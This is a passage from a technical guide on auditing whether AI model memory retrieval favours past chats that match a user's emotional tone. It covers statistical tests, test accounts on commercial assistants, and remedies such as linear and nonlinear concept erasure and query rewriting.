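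Kulshrestha and colleagues compared the results with the tweets that matched the query, not with all of Twitter. For the synthetic users, the share for a topic and the share for the whole history are the same by design. In a donated history, the two shares will usually differ, and H should be the share for the topic.

Their score also gives more weight to higher-ranked results. In a list of five, the first result counts for 46 percent of the score and the last for 4 percent. This weighting makes sense for people, who read from the top and often stop early. An assistant usually puts all five chats in the prompt, so equal weights are a reasonable default.

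### Reading the pattern

The table shows what different results would mean for a history that is half unhappy. All the figures are invented.

| After negative queries | After positive queries | Tone match | Skew | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | Tone has no visible effect |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.10 | The search favours unhappy chats whatever the query |
| 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0 | The search favours chats in the same mood as the query |
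| 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.10 | Both effects occur together |
| 0.42 | 0.58 | −0.16 | 0 | The search favours chats in the opposite mood |

The last pattern could come from a reranker that picks encouraging memories for someone who is upset. The first pattern can also appear when k is so large that the search returns nearly every chat on the topic, so the tester should use a smaller k.

The neutral query shows which mood is responsible for a tone match. If it returns a negative share of 0.52, the same as the cheerful query in the fourth row, then cheerfulness has no effect on the results and distress accounts for the whole 0.16 difference. The skew of 0.10 would also overstate the bias for a user in a neutral mood, who would get only 0.02 more than the history's negative share. If the neutral query returns 0.60 instead, the two moods shift the results equally in opposite directions.

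An average near zero can also hide effects that cancel out. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,120 accounts run on X for 24 days around the 2024 US election. A language model controlled each account according to one of 14 personas. Accounts with the same persona followed the same instructions but could differ in the age, gender or location that X could see, much as Helen and Joan differ only in their feelings. Averaged over all the personas, these differences had almost no detectable effect on what the accounts saw. Within single personas, the effects went in different directions, and about twice as many were statistically significant as chance would predict. A memory search might similarly match on tone for users who write about their feelings at length and do the opposite for users who are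 often sarcastic. Testers should therefore report results by user and topic as well as overall.

### Could the difference be chance?

For each pair of queries, the tester subtracts the positive query's negative share from the negative query's. If tone had no effect, each difference would be as likely to fall below zero as above it. A sign-flip test randomly reverses the signs of these differences many times and counts how often the new average is at least as far from zero as the real one. Tang and colleagues used 50,000 rounds of flips for their political queries.

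Suppose, for example, that six users each have a positive average difference. Of the 2⁶ = 64 ways to assign the signs, only two (all positive and all negative) give an average as far from zero as the observed one, so the p-value is 2/64, or about 0.03.

Tang and colleagues also used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which replaces the differences with their ranks. This test is less convenient for short lists. With k = 5, the negative share can change only in steps of 0.2, so many differences will be tied or zero.

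The sign-flip example uses one average per user because queries to the same history aren't independent. One user's writing style may produce a large tone match on every topic, and counting that user's four topics separately would make the result look more certain than it is. Twins share all their facts, so they should count as one unit.

To estimate the margin of error, the tester draws users at random with replacement, keeps all the query pairs of each user drawn, and recalculates the tone match. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the results gives a confidence interval. Tang and colleagues did this 5,000 times, but drew source articles instead of users because several of their queries came from the same article. The interval would be unreliable with only six users and much more reliable with a few dozen.

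Shuffling the labels is a useful check on the calculation. The tester keeps the retrieved lists unchanged, randomly reassigns the labels "happy" and "unhappy" among the chats on each topic, and recalculates both measures. For the synthetic users, both should average about zero over many shuffles. If they don't, there is probably a mistake in the code or the baseline.

In a donated history, the shuffled tone match may differ from zero because tone varies with topic. Suppose that most of a user's chats about illness are unhappy, and that "I feel sick about it" retrieves some of them. Shuffling within topics leaves illness a mostly unhappy topic, so some of the difference between worried and cheerful queries will remain. This remaining difference comes from the subject of the retrieved chats, not their tone.

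### Taking out shared words

The tester should also run every query through BM25. If a dense retriever has a tone match of 0.16 and BM25 has one of 0.02, shared words alone probably can't explain the dense retriever's result. If BM25 also reaches 0.16, shared words could explain the whole result, although the dense retriever might still be responding to something else. BM25 gives some chats identical scores, including Helen's two interview chats, so the program should break ties at random. Otherwise, storage order could determine which chats it returns.

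A regression can estimate how much of the tone match would remain without shared words. For each pair of queries, the tester calculates how much the BM25 lead of the unhappy chats grows when the query changes from cheerful to worried. If x is that growth, the regression is

difference in negative share = α + βx + error

The intercept, α, is the expected tone match when changing the query gives unhappy chats no extra advantage in shared words. If α is 0.10, β is 0.03 and the average x is 2, the original tone match is 0.10 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.16, and shared words account for 0.06 of it.

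This works best if some pairs have an x of zero, as the interview queries do. If every pair has a large x, the intercept is an extrapolation to a kind of query that nobody tested. The regression also assumes a straight-line relationship, but shared words may matter a lot when scores are close and hardly at all otherwise.

It can also remove too much. Tang and colleagues call their own vocabulary control conservative, because a difference in vocabulary between two groups may itself be part of the bias. As with repeated emoticons, the tester should report both figures, because 0.16 describes what happens to the user, while 0.10 is closer to the effect of feeling without repeated words.

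### How many pairs of queries

The number of pairs needed depends on the size of the effect and on how much the differences vary. A standard approximation is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the paired differences and δ is the tone match the tester wants to be able to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5 percent. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 percent power, which means that a study of this size would detect a real effect of size δ four times out of five.

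| Tone match to detect | Pairs needed if σ = 0.28 | Users with four topics each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | about 24 | 6 |
| 0.03 | about 680 | 170 |

The figure of 0.28 is a guess based on the political searches. The confidence intervals that Tang and colleagues report for ten results imply standard deviations of about 0.23 to 0.30. Swapping one of their ten articles changes their score by 0.2, and swapping one of five chats changes the negative share by the same amount, so a standard deviation of 0.28 is about 1.4 swaps in either case. The spread may be different for chats than for news articles, so a tester should run a small pilot and use its standard deviation instead.

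A tone match of 0.03 amounts to about one swap in every seven pairs, which is within the range Tang and colleagues found for political lean. If mood has a similar effect on memory search, a test with a handful of synthetic users will probably miss it.

Even 680 pairs may be too few, because the formula treats them as independent. If each user contributes m pairs and the differences within a user have correlation ρ, the test needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many pairs. With four pairs per user and a correlation of 0.1, that factor is 1.3, which raises the number of users from 170 to about 221.

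Testers also shouldn't take a non-significant result as proof that there is no tone match. With 24 independent pairs, the margin of error is about ±0.11, so an estimate of zero is still compatible with a tone match of 0.10. With 680 pairs, the margin is about ±0.02.

### When the memory system is open

Testers can learn the most from an open-source memory system or their own company's product, because they can record the similarity scores, the query the system searched with, the list after each step and the final prompt. Calculating both measures after each step shows where a bias enters or disappears. For example, the tone match might be 0.16 after the similarity search and 0.04 after the system adds points for recency and importance, while the skew rises from 0.02 to 0.10. Changing the embedding model would then do little for the user, since most of the bias in the prompt comes from the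 added points.

With open access, the tester can also easily compare a change of tone with ordinary rewording. The tester writes each worried query in two ways that express the same feeling and counts how many of the five retrieved chats change. If switching from worried to cheerful replaces no more chats than rewording does, only a consistent shift in the tone of the retrieved chats would be evidence that tone matters.

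A similarity search with fixed embeddings should return the same list every time, so this part of the test needs no repeats. Any step in which a language model writes the query or reranks the chats can give different results each time, so the tester should run it several times.

### Test accounts on commercial assistants

Testers have to study a closed product from the outside. In an algorithm audit, they send a system many inputs, record the outputs and infer how it works, as *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) explains. Auditors often use test accounts that imitate real users, called sock puppets.

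*YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022) divides such an audit into two phases. Test accounts first watched videos with a particular political ideology, and the researchers then tested, under controlled conditions, what YouTube recommended to those accounts. An audit of memory can do the same by entering Helen's chats first and then sending the queries.

Leaving some time between the two phases makes sense because an assistant may process old chats in the background. In *Dead Men Tell No Tales* (2025), a study of what chatbots do with dead people's data, the researchers gave six ChatGPT and Replika accounts invented names, hobbies and card numbers, then waited a day before asking questions.

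#### Products that show which chats they used

Some assistants show which past chats contributed to a reply. Anthropic says Claude's searches of past chats appear as tool calls in the conversation, with citations that link to the original chats. OpenAI says ChatGPT may show a list of sources below the reply, which can include past chats. The tester can calculate the negative share of these chats in the same way as for a top-k list.

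However, ChatGPT may not cite every chat that the search returned. OpenAI warns that the sources may not show everything that shaped a response. If ChatGPT retrieved both of Helen's interview chats but listed only the one it relied on, the negative share would partly reflect which chats the model used after the search.

The number of cited chats will also vary, and some replies will cite none. Leaving those replies out could bias the result if worried messages lead to a search more often than cheerful ones. It is better to report how often each kind of message produced any citations, then compare the two kinds on the number of unhappy chats cited minus the number of happy ones, counting a reply without citations as zero.

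By default, Claude's memory doesn't store sensitive subjects such as health. Claude might therefore leave out "I feel ashamed of myself, and I'm scared" as a health matter, but store the fact that the user came home delighted. That would skew the stored memories towards happy ones before the tester runs any query. Claude has separate settings for this memory and for searching past chats, so the tester can pause the memory and test the search alone, though the search is available only on paid plans.

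A list of stored memories can't replace citations. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) audited the memories of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, using two invented people with 83 personal attributes each. After ordinary conversations, asking about each attribute directly revealed, on average, 21 percentage points more of the attributes than the memory lists users can see. Gemini's and Copilot's lists showed none.

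#### Products that show only their replies

If an assistant doesn't show its sources, the tester can plant a distinctive detail in each chat and look for it in the replies. Helen's library chat could include "They asked how I would lend an umbrella", and her museum chat could include "They asked how I would store a trumpet". If a reply to the worried query mentions the umbrella, some record of the library chat must have reached the model.

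Jarin and colleagues similarly planted details, giving their invented people rare but plausible attribute values so that a correct answer was unlikely to come from the model's general knowledge. *MemAudit* (2026), which also tests memory with simulated users, describes leakage as the central difficulty, because an assistant may be able to find the answer in the conversation. Helen's queries must therefore not mention umbrellas or trumpets.

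The details also have to be neutral, equally memorable and useful enough for the assistant to repeat. A room number would be easy to count, but the assistant would have little reason to mention it. An interview question is more relevant to someone who has another interview the next day. The umbrella appears in the unhappy chat in Helen's history and in the happy one in Joan's, so averaging over the twins cancels any advantage it has over the trumpet.

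This method measures the search and the model's choice together. A detail appears in a reply only if the search returns the chat and the model then decides to mention the detail:

P(detail appears) = P(chat returned) × P(detail mentioned, if returned)

The table gives two invented results for a worried query.

| Search | Chat | Returned | Mentioned if returned | Appears in reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
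| Ignores tone | Unhappy | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Ignores tone | Happy | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Favours unhappy chats | Unhappy | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Favours unhappy chats | Happy | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

When the search ignores tone, unhappy details still appear more often in the replies because the model tends to choose them. When the search favours unhappy chats, the replies look balanced because the model mentions the happy interview to cheer the user up. The tester sees only the last column and can't tell from it what the search did.

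The tester may be able to estimate the model's part separately by turning memory off, pasting both of Helen's chats into a message with the worried query, and counting the details in the reply. If the umbrella appears in 50 percent of these replies and the trumpet in 30 percent, dividing the memory test's 0.40 by 0.50 and its 0.24 by 0.30 gives 0.80 for both chats, which suggests that the search treated them equally. This assumes that the model uses pasted chats in the same way as retrieved ones, which may well be wrong, particularly if the product stores summaries or retrieves other chats at the same time.

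When a detail doesn't appear, the system may never have stored it. To check, the tester can ask directly, "Has an interviewer ever asked me about an umbrella?" This question has to come after the main test because it names the detail, which alone could bring back the chat. Jarin and colleagues found that asking about single attributes revealed, on average, 19 percentage points more of them than asking in general what the assistant remembered. If direct questions recover details from happy chats much more often than from unhappy ones, the bias probably arose when the system stored the chats.

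### Keeping one query from affecting the next

Earlier queries can affect later results even without long-term memory. For *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017), Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues searched Google from Boston for "hawaii" and then for "urban outfitters", a clothing shop. The results included the shop's branches in Hawaii as well as the one in Boston. The researchers varied the wait between searches to measure how long this effect lasted.

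If an assistant stores its conversations, a worried query may become a memory and affect later searches, however long the tester waits between them. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, avoided carryover between tests by using each test account only once. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) used 120 accounts on X that didn't interact with the posts they saw, because interactions can create feedback loops that hide the system's original bias.

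Deleting the history and reusing the account is risky. Jarin and colleagues deleted all chats and memories, waited 48 hours and then asked about the attributes again. All five assistants still disclosed some of them, Claude in 2 percent of responses and ChatGPT in 18 percent. An assistant on Helen's old account might therefore use some memories about Helen when answering Joan.

ChatGPT's temporary chats may avoid this problem. They can use existing memories but don't create or update any, so a tester could send many queries to one account without adding to its history. OpenAI's help page doesn't specify whether temporary chats can also search past chats, so the tester would first need to check this with a planted detail. Temporary chats can also run without personalisation, and any planted details that appear in that mode must be lucky guesses or have been given away by the query.

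Replies to very distressed queries might reflect a safety feature instead of the ordinary memory search. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT may use some context for safety in rare, high-risk situations, even when memory is off. Queries that suggest a crisis might trigger this, but queries about being nervous before an interview are unlikely to.

### Repeats and updates

Two identical accounts can get different results from the same query. Hannák and colleagues list several causes in web search, including updates to the index, differences between data centres and experiments the company runs on some users. They measured this noise with a duplicate account and attributed a difference to personalisation only if it was larger than the noise. For a memory audit, the tester can give two accounts the same history and send both the same worried query. The difference in their negative shares shows how much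 variation to expect when tone stays the same.

Repeating each query reduces this noise. Jarin and colleagues repeated every configuration three times. Suppose that the 0.28 consists of a standard deviation of 0.20 between pairs and another 0.20 from one run to the next. Averaging r runs gives

σ = √(0.20² + 0.20²/r)

With three runs, σ falls to 0.23 and the number of pairs needed to detect a tone match of 0.03 falls from about 680 to about 460, but the total number of queries doubles. Repeats are therefore worthwhile mainly when entering a new history takes much more work than sending another query, as it usually does with commercial assistants.

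The work an outside audit requires limits what it can detect. Jarin and colleagues had to automate a web browser because the assistants' programming interfaces don't include long-term memory. Their roughly 3,800 sessions took about 400 hours over two months, even though they used only two invented people. An audit with 170 synthetic users and 40 chats each would need 6,800 chats before the first query. Most outside testers could realistically detect a tone match of 0.16, but not one of 0.03.

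The product may also change during the audit. Meta AI and Perplexity dropped their long-term memory while Jarin and colleagues were preparing their study, so the researchers had to exclude both. ChatGPT's memory changed at least twice in the first half of 2026. An update in January made it more reliable at finding details in past chats and began listing the chats used as sources, according to a release note quoted in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT’s improved memory makes it feel way more personal* (2026). The search changed again on 5 May, according to a copy of another release note, Devicebase's *Memory sources and more personalized responses in ChatGPT* (2026).

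If the tester sent all the worried queries in April and all the cheerful ones in May, an update between the two months could easily look like a tone match. Sending both versions of a query within minutes of each other, in random order, largely prevents this. The tester should also record the date, model and memory settings for every reply, and send a small fixed set of queries every day to detect unannounced changes. Hannák and colleagues expected their findings to hold only for a limited time and recommended repeating the measurements from time to time. A result for ChatGPT's memory search likewise applies only to the version tested.

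### Terms of service

Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, point out that most platforms forbid test accounts in their terms of service. Some platforms may also be able to detect these accounts and treat them differently. Detection can distort the results, because an assistant that limits memory for suspicious accounts would appear less biased than it is with real users. It can also restrict access. Jarin and colleagues excluded Grok because its bot detection prevented reliable automated testing.

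Morosini and colleagues cite a 2018 US court decision, in Sandvig v. Barr, as permitting breaches of platforms' terms of service for research. They also checked the legality of their audit with a law clinic. Their reading rests on one US case about online platforms, and it may not apply to chat assistants or in other countries. A company could still close the accounts, so a tester should read each assistant's terms, take legal advice and ask the company for permission where possible.

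Morosini and colleagues also limited the effect on other people by having their accounts react to existing posts but not write any. A test of private chat memory affects other users much less, since nobody else sees Helen's messages. If the company refuses permission, volunteers could send the queries from their own accounts and share only the tone of the retrieved chats.

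## Reducing a tone match, and when it is a fault

Whether a tone match needs fixing depends on what the user wants from the search. Suppose a user writes, "It would have been Mum's birthday today and I can't stop crying." The history contains a chat from the week after the funeral and a much older one that begins, "Ordered Mum's birthday cake, she's going to love it." The cake chat may be closer in subject, since both messages are about her birthday. But the user may well want the assistant to recall the chat about grief, and a reply that mentioned the cake could hurt. The feeling is a large part of what the message is about, so a search that ignored it would probably do worse.

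A tone match is a fault when it leaves out a relevant memory. In the interview example, the April and June interviews are equally relevant to tomorrow's, but if the search returns only the June one, the reply draws on the freezing and the crying and omits the interview that went well. A cheerful message can cause the same problem. Someone who writes, "My brother wants to borrow money again and I'm in a generous mood", would benefit from the unhappy chat about the last loan, which the brother never repaid.

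### When a match is a fault

One workable test counts a tone match as a fault when it displaces memories that are at least as relevant to the request. The tester runs the worried query and its neutral version, then lists the memories that only the worried query returned and those that only the neutral one returned. Raters see the request and one memory from each list, without the scores, and judge which would help more. The swap is a fault if they pick the memory from the neutral query or judge the two equal.

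In the earlier invented example, a worried query returned 0.8 more unhappy chats than a cheerful one. If raters found the displaced chat at least as relevant as its replacement in three out of four swaps, that would be 0.6 faults per pair of queries. For the synthetic users Helen and Joan, nearly every swap between the two chats on a topic would count as a fault, because the chats contain equivalent facts.

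When the search returns only one memory (k = 1) and two are equally relevant, it has to leave one out, so a single omission is little evidence of a fault. It is a fault if the search repeatedly leaves out the happy memory when the query is worried. If k is large enough to return both, the tone match changes their order but leaves neither out.

The difficult part is deciding what the user is asking for. "What should I remember from the earlier ones?" is a request for facts. When a user asks "Have I felt like this before?", an unhappy memory is the right answer because the user is asking about a feeling. The message about Mum's birthday contains no explicit request, and raters may disagree about what the user wants. A tester should therefore include some queries about feelings and check that a remedy doesn't ruin the results for those queries.

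### The argument for keeping more of the feeling

Some researchers want embeddings to contain more of what people imply, which conflicts with removing tone. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers train and test embedding models mainly on surface meaning, such as shared topics and paraphrases. They want models to also capture what a sentence implies, the speaker's attitude and the social signals in a choice of words. For example, "Bart managed to pass the test" implies that nobody expected him to. The speaker's attitude includes positive or negative evaluation, which is close to valence.

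Their pilot study tested 14 embedding models on seven datasets, none of which measures emotional tone directly. A baseline that uses only the words in a text averaged 62.2 percent accuracy, a version of Sentence-BERT averaged 64.8 percent, and the best model, GTE-Qwen, averaged 75.2 percent. The paper calls the gains over the baseline marginal, which is a fairer description of the weaker models than of GTE-Qwen's 13-point gain. On the one dataset about speakers' attitudes, OpenAI's larger model reached 83.7 percent, compared with 73.4 percent for the baseline.

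The main practical argument is that embeddings often determine which texts the later parts of a system receive. If an embedding loses the speaker's attitude and the search misses texts as a result, a language model can't use them later. Sun and colleagues acknowledge the opposing view, that surface meaning is enough for many searches and that language models are better suited to the rest. They also want an embedding to preserve implied meaning only where it matters for the task. That fits the test for a fault fairly well, because the feeling matters when someone is grieving and much less when they ask for interview tips.

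Their training proposals could nevertheless increase a tone match. They recommend examples with similar surface meanings but different implied meanings, and tone pairs would be an obvious source. Training on these pairs would make the embeddings of the miserable and delighted versions of a message less similar. If their similarity fell from 0.95 to 0.90, the largest possible tone match would double, from 0.1 to 0.2.

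### Removing a direction

Linear concept erasure removes a property from embeddings by finding the direction that carries it and removing the embeddings' variation along that direction. The simplest estimate of the direction, which Lyngbaek and colleagues used, is the average embedding of positive texts minus the average embedding of negative texts. This estimate relies on differences other than sentiment averaging out, as random noise would.

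An invented example shows the steps, using two numbers per embedding and two tone pairs, one about an interview and one about a dinner for friends.

| Text | Embedding | Amount along the tone direction | After erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miserable interview | (7, 1) | 5 | (4, −3) |
| Delighted interview | (10, 5) | 10 | (4, −3) |
| Miserable dinner | (−1, 7) | 5 | (−4, 3) |
| Delighted dinner | (2, 11) | 10 | (−4, 3) |

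The happy texts average (6, 8) and the unhappy ones (3, 4). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the direction with length 1 is w = (0.6, 0.8). Erasure then subtracts from each embedding x whatever it has along w:

x′ = x − (x · w) w

For the miserable interview, x · w = 7 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 5, and subtracting 5w = (3, 4) leaves (4, −3). The delighted interview lands on the same point, so the two versions now score the same for every query. The interview and the dinner remain far apart. With only two numbers, erasure leaves all the texts on one line, but an embedding of 768 numbers would still have 767 dimensions.

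Real tone pairs won't all differ along the same direction. If fear and grief also shift embeddings in directions of their own, removing the shared direction leaves those differences in place. The system could remove more directions, but removing each one is likely to remove some other information too.

A system could also erase the direction w from the query alone. Once the query has no component along w, a memory's component along w adds nothing to their dot product. The stored embeddings could then stay as they are, and the system could skip the erasure when the user asks about a feeling. This proposal follows from the arithmetic but has not been tested.

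### What linear erasure did for document search

Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, used a more careful version called LEACE. It looks for the matrix P that changes the embeddings as little as possible on average, on condition that no linear relationship with the unwanted label remains:

minimise the average of ‖Px − x‖², subject to Cov(Px, label) = 0

With two labels, the condition means that both groups' embeddings have the same average after erasure. Fan and colleagues erased the source or language of documents from the embeddings of ten models. One test used a summary of a Swiss court decision to search for its counterpart in another language. With E5-large, the counterpart of a German or Italian summary came first in 18 percent of searches before erasure and 83 percent after. The gains were smaller for summaries of US Supreme Court cases from different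 sources. With MiniLM, for example, the share rose from 23 to 31 percent when the sources were Wikipedia and LexisNexis.

Removing tone would probably change a memory search much less. The gains in these tests were larger when one direction accounted for more of the variation among the embeddings (correlation 0.79). Language can dominate a mixed collection, but the sentiment direction accounted for only 2.4 to 6.7 percent of the variation in the film reviews Naser Moghadasi studied.

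To check whether erasure does harm, Fan and colleagues also applied two of their erasers to standard tests of legal and news search. Average performance didn't fall. But those erasers removed differences between sources in other collections, and those differences may hardly matter in the standard tests. Tone is more closely connected with what people write about, so removing it could do more damage. Fan and colleagues also note mixed results from earlier work on removing language information from multilingual search, and suggest that searches with short queries may benefit less than comparisons between whole documents. If so, erasure may help less when the query is a one-line message to an assistant.

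A tone direction estimated from unbalanced texts mixes tone with subject, so erasing it could make chats about a funeral harder to find. *Topic Bias in Emotion Classification* (2023) shows that the two are also hard to separate when the goal is to remove the subject. Removing topic information from emotion classifiers mostly made them worse when the training and test texts shared topics, although it helped on one collection. One method did reduce the strong influence of death as a topic when the classifiers were applied to new topics. Tone pairs avoid much of this problem because both versions have the same subject, but they are hardest to write for subjects such as grief.

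Even a perfect erasure of tone would make some searches worse. The query "Have I felt like this before?" contains little besides a feeling, so the search would have almost nothing left to match.

### Traces that linear erasure leaves

Linear erasure gives two groups of texts the same average embedding, but the groups can still be easy to tell apart. Suppose that, after erasure, one number in the embedding is 0.2 in frightened texts, −0.2 in grieving ones and 0 in happy ones. If frightened and grieving texts are equally common, the unhappy and happy texts both average 0, and LEACE has nothing left to remove. A nonlinear probe could still identify every unhappy text by checking whether the number is far from zero.

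Such a trace could still affect a search. A frightened query's similarity score would rise by 0.04 (0.2 × 0.2) with a frightened memory, fall by 0.04 with a grieving one and stay the same with a happy one. The effect averages to zero over all the unhappy memories. But the search returns the highest-scoring memories, so frightened memories would still rank above equally relevant happy ones. After linear erasure, a tester should therefore check the retrieved lists as well as the average scores.

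Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, tried to remove gender, safety and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) from the internal states of 13 language models, and measured how much of each property remained. After LEACE, a new nonlinear probe was still about 18 percentage points more accurate on average than always guessing the more common label. Linear methods were enough to remove sycophancy, but gender was much harder to remove because it was closely linked to profession, which the researchers wanted to keep.

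### Nonlinear erasure and its costs

*Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (Knobbout, 2022) used a nonlinear method to reduce the sentiment information, which is close to emotional tone, in embeddings of 25,000 film reviews. One network rewrote the embeddings, a second reconstructed the originals from the rewritten versions, and a third predicted sentiment from the rewritten versions. The training rewarded good reconstruction and poor prediction. After three rounds, new classifiers predicted sentiment with 53 percent accuracy, compared with 79 to 81 percent before. Guessing gives 50 percent.

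Erasure also changed how the reviews grouped by similarity. Before erasure, one of the largest groups had "worst", "waste" and "bad" as its typical words, and another had "great", "recommend" and "excellent". Afterwards, the largest groups were mostly about subjects such as horror, comedy and acting. This suggests that erasure can make similarity depend more on subject and less on sentiment. However, Knobbout didn't test search, and each extra round of erasure made the reconstruction less accurate. A stronger classifier might still find some sentiment.

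Newer methods remove more. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) describes a method that gradually reduces any statistical dependence between the embedding and the unwanted property, and tracks what is lost along the way. In the paper's main tests with BERT, the best earlier methods left the property detectable at 8 to 14 points above chance, while the new method brought detection down to about chance.

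In one test, Akbari and colleagues removed race from embeddings of tweets while trying to keep sentiment. Little sentiment was lost when they supplied sentiment labels, but the loss was more noticeable without them. More was also lost when the sample was lopsided, for example when 80 percent of the happy tweets were in African American English and 80 percent of the sad ones were in Standard American English. Similarly, removing sadness using a history in which most of the sad messages were about illness would probably also remove some information about illness.

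Avitan and colleagues train a probe to detect the property, then move each embedding in steps that make detection harder, but only in directions in which similar natural embeddings already vary. They set a limit of three points on the loss of accuracy for the information they wanted to keep, and their best version stayed within it for 37 of the 39 combinations of model and property. Over those 37, the probe's advantage averaged about zero, and in 32 of them it was within half a point of zero. The method took about eight minutes on one high-end graphics processor, compared with a few seconds for LEACE.

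Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) explain in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* when erasure could remove an unwanted property and nothing else. One network produces the erased embedding, and a second reconstructs the original from that embedding and the property's label. If the reconstruction is perfect and the erased embedding is statistically independent of the label, only the unwanted property has been removed. The proof assumes that the property is independent of everything else in the text. Tone isn't, because people feel bad about bad events, and removing every clue to a user's misery would mean removing much of what happened. In a simulation, small departures from independence caused only small losses, but the link between mood and events in a real history may be strong.

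Their method can also reconstruct an embedding with a different label. If it worked for tone, a system could turn the embedding of a worried query into a cheerful version, search with both and merge the results. That would keep the June interview available and make the April memory easier to find, but this proposal is also untested.

None of the three 2026 methods targeted emotional tone. Akbari et al. and Avitan et al. also measured what information survived mainly with predictors rather than searches. As with tone, a predictor may still identify the subject from an embedding after its nearest neighbours have become worse matches, so a developer would need to test retrieval separately.

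### Searching with a neutral query

A developer can prevent a tone match without changing the embeddings by having a language model remove the feeling from the query, leaving a neutral one such as "past job interviews". But this leaves any overall valence skew in place.

The evidence on rewriting comes from other biases, not from emotional tone. Goyal and colleagues tested 24 combinations of retriever and bias. Rewriting reduced the number that showed a statistically significant bias from 21 to 13, though part of that drop came from noisier scores. The preference for short documents remained the strongest bias.

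For the user who can't stop crying, a neutral query such as "Mum's birthday" might return a memory of the cake. The rewriting model's prompt could include an instruction to keep a feeling in the query when the user asks about one or seems to want to talk about it. This remedy depends on how the model interprets the message, but a mistake affects only one search, whereas poorly erasing tone from the stored embeddings affects every search.

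### Instructions to the embedding model

Some embedding models accept an instruction with the text, so a developer could ask for "past messages about the same kind of event, whatever the writer's mood", though the model may still match on mood. Sun and colleagues consider such models a promising way to take the user's purpose into account, but warn that a model can follow instructions and still miss implied meaning.

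Switching Jina's model from its retrieval setting to its classification setting made its rankings follow sentiment much more closely, so a different setting or instruction might make them follow it less. But that test used fixed settings and film reviews, and an instruction to disregard mood is still only a proposal. The wording could easily backfire because embedding models handle negation unreliably, and "ignore sadness" might bring the query closer to sad memories. Asking for "the same kind of event" seems safer.

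If the developer adds the instruction only to the query, the stored embeddings stay the same and the instruction can change with each request. If the memories need it too, the system has to re-embed the whole history, and a single instruction would have to suit both the interview and the grief.

### Mixing near-tied memories

The last remedy keeps the scores and changes only how the system fills the final places. The system still retrieves memories that score clearly above the cut-off. Among those near the cut-off, it picks a mixture of tones instead of the highest scores. The table gives invented scores for a worried query with k = 3.

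| Memory | Tone | Score |
|---|---|---|
| June interview | Unhappy | 0.64 |
| Rejection letter | Unhappy | 0.63 |
| Phone interview | Unhappy | 0.62 |
| April interview | Happy | 0.61 |
| Practice interview | Happy | 0.60 |
| Stomach bug | Unhappy | 0.47 |

An ordinary search returns the first three memories, all unhappy. Suppose the rule treats scores within 0.025 of the third-highest as tied. The first five memories are then eligible for the three places, and alternating between tones selects June, April and the rejection letter, leaving out the stomach bug. No memory can displace another that scores more than 0.05 higher, which limits the loss of relevance. The width of the band has to suit the embedding model, since 0.05 is a large difference in some models and a small one in others.

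Alternating requires a tone label for every memory, and a classifier will get some labels wrong, particularly for sarcastic messages. Alternating can also make a history seem happier than it was. If 80 of 100 messages about a job hunt are unhappy, happy messages would still get half of the tied places. Choosing at random among the tied memories needs no labels and, on average, keeps their actual proportions. In the table, that would give an average of 1.8 unhappy memories out of three instead of all three, though the same question could bring back different memories each time.

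This rule is also a proposal, and the studies of erasure and rewriting provide no evidence about it. It suits the interview example better than the grief example, because a user who wants to talk about the funeral gains little if the search sometimes returns the birthday cake memory at random.
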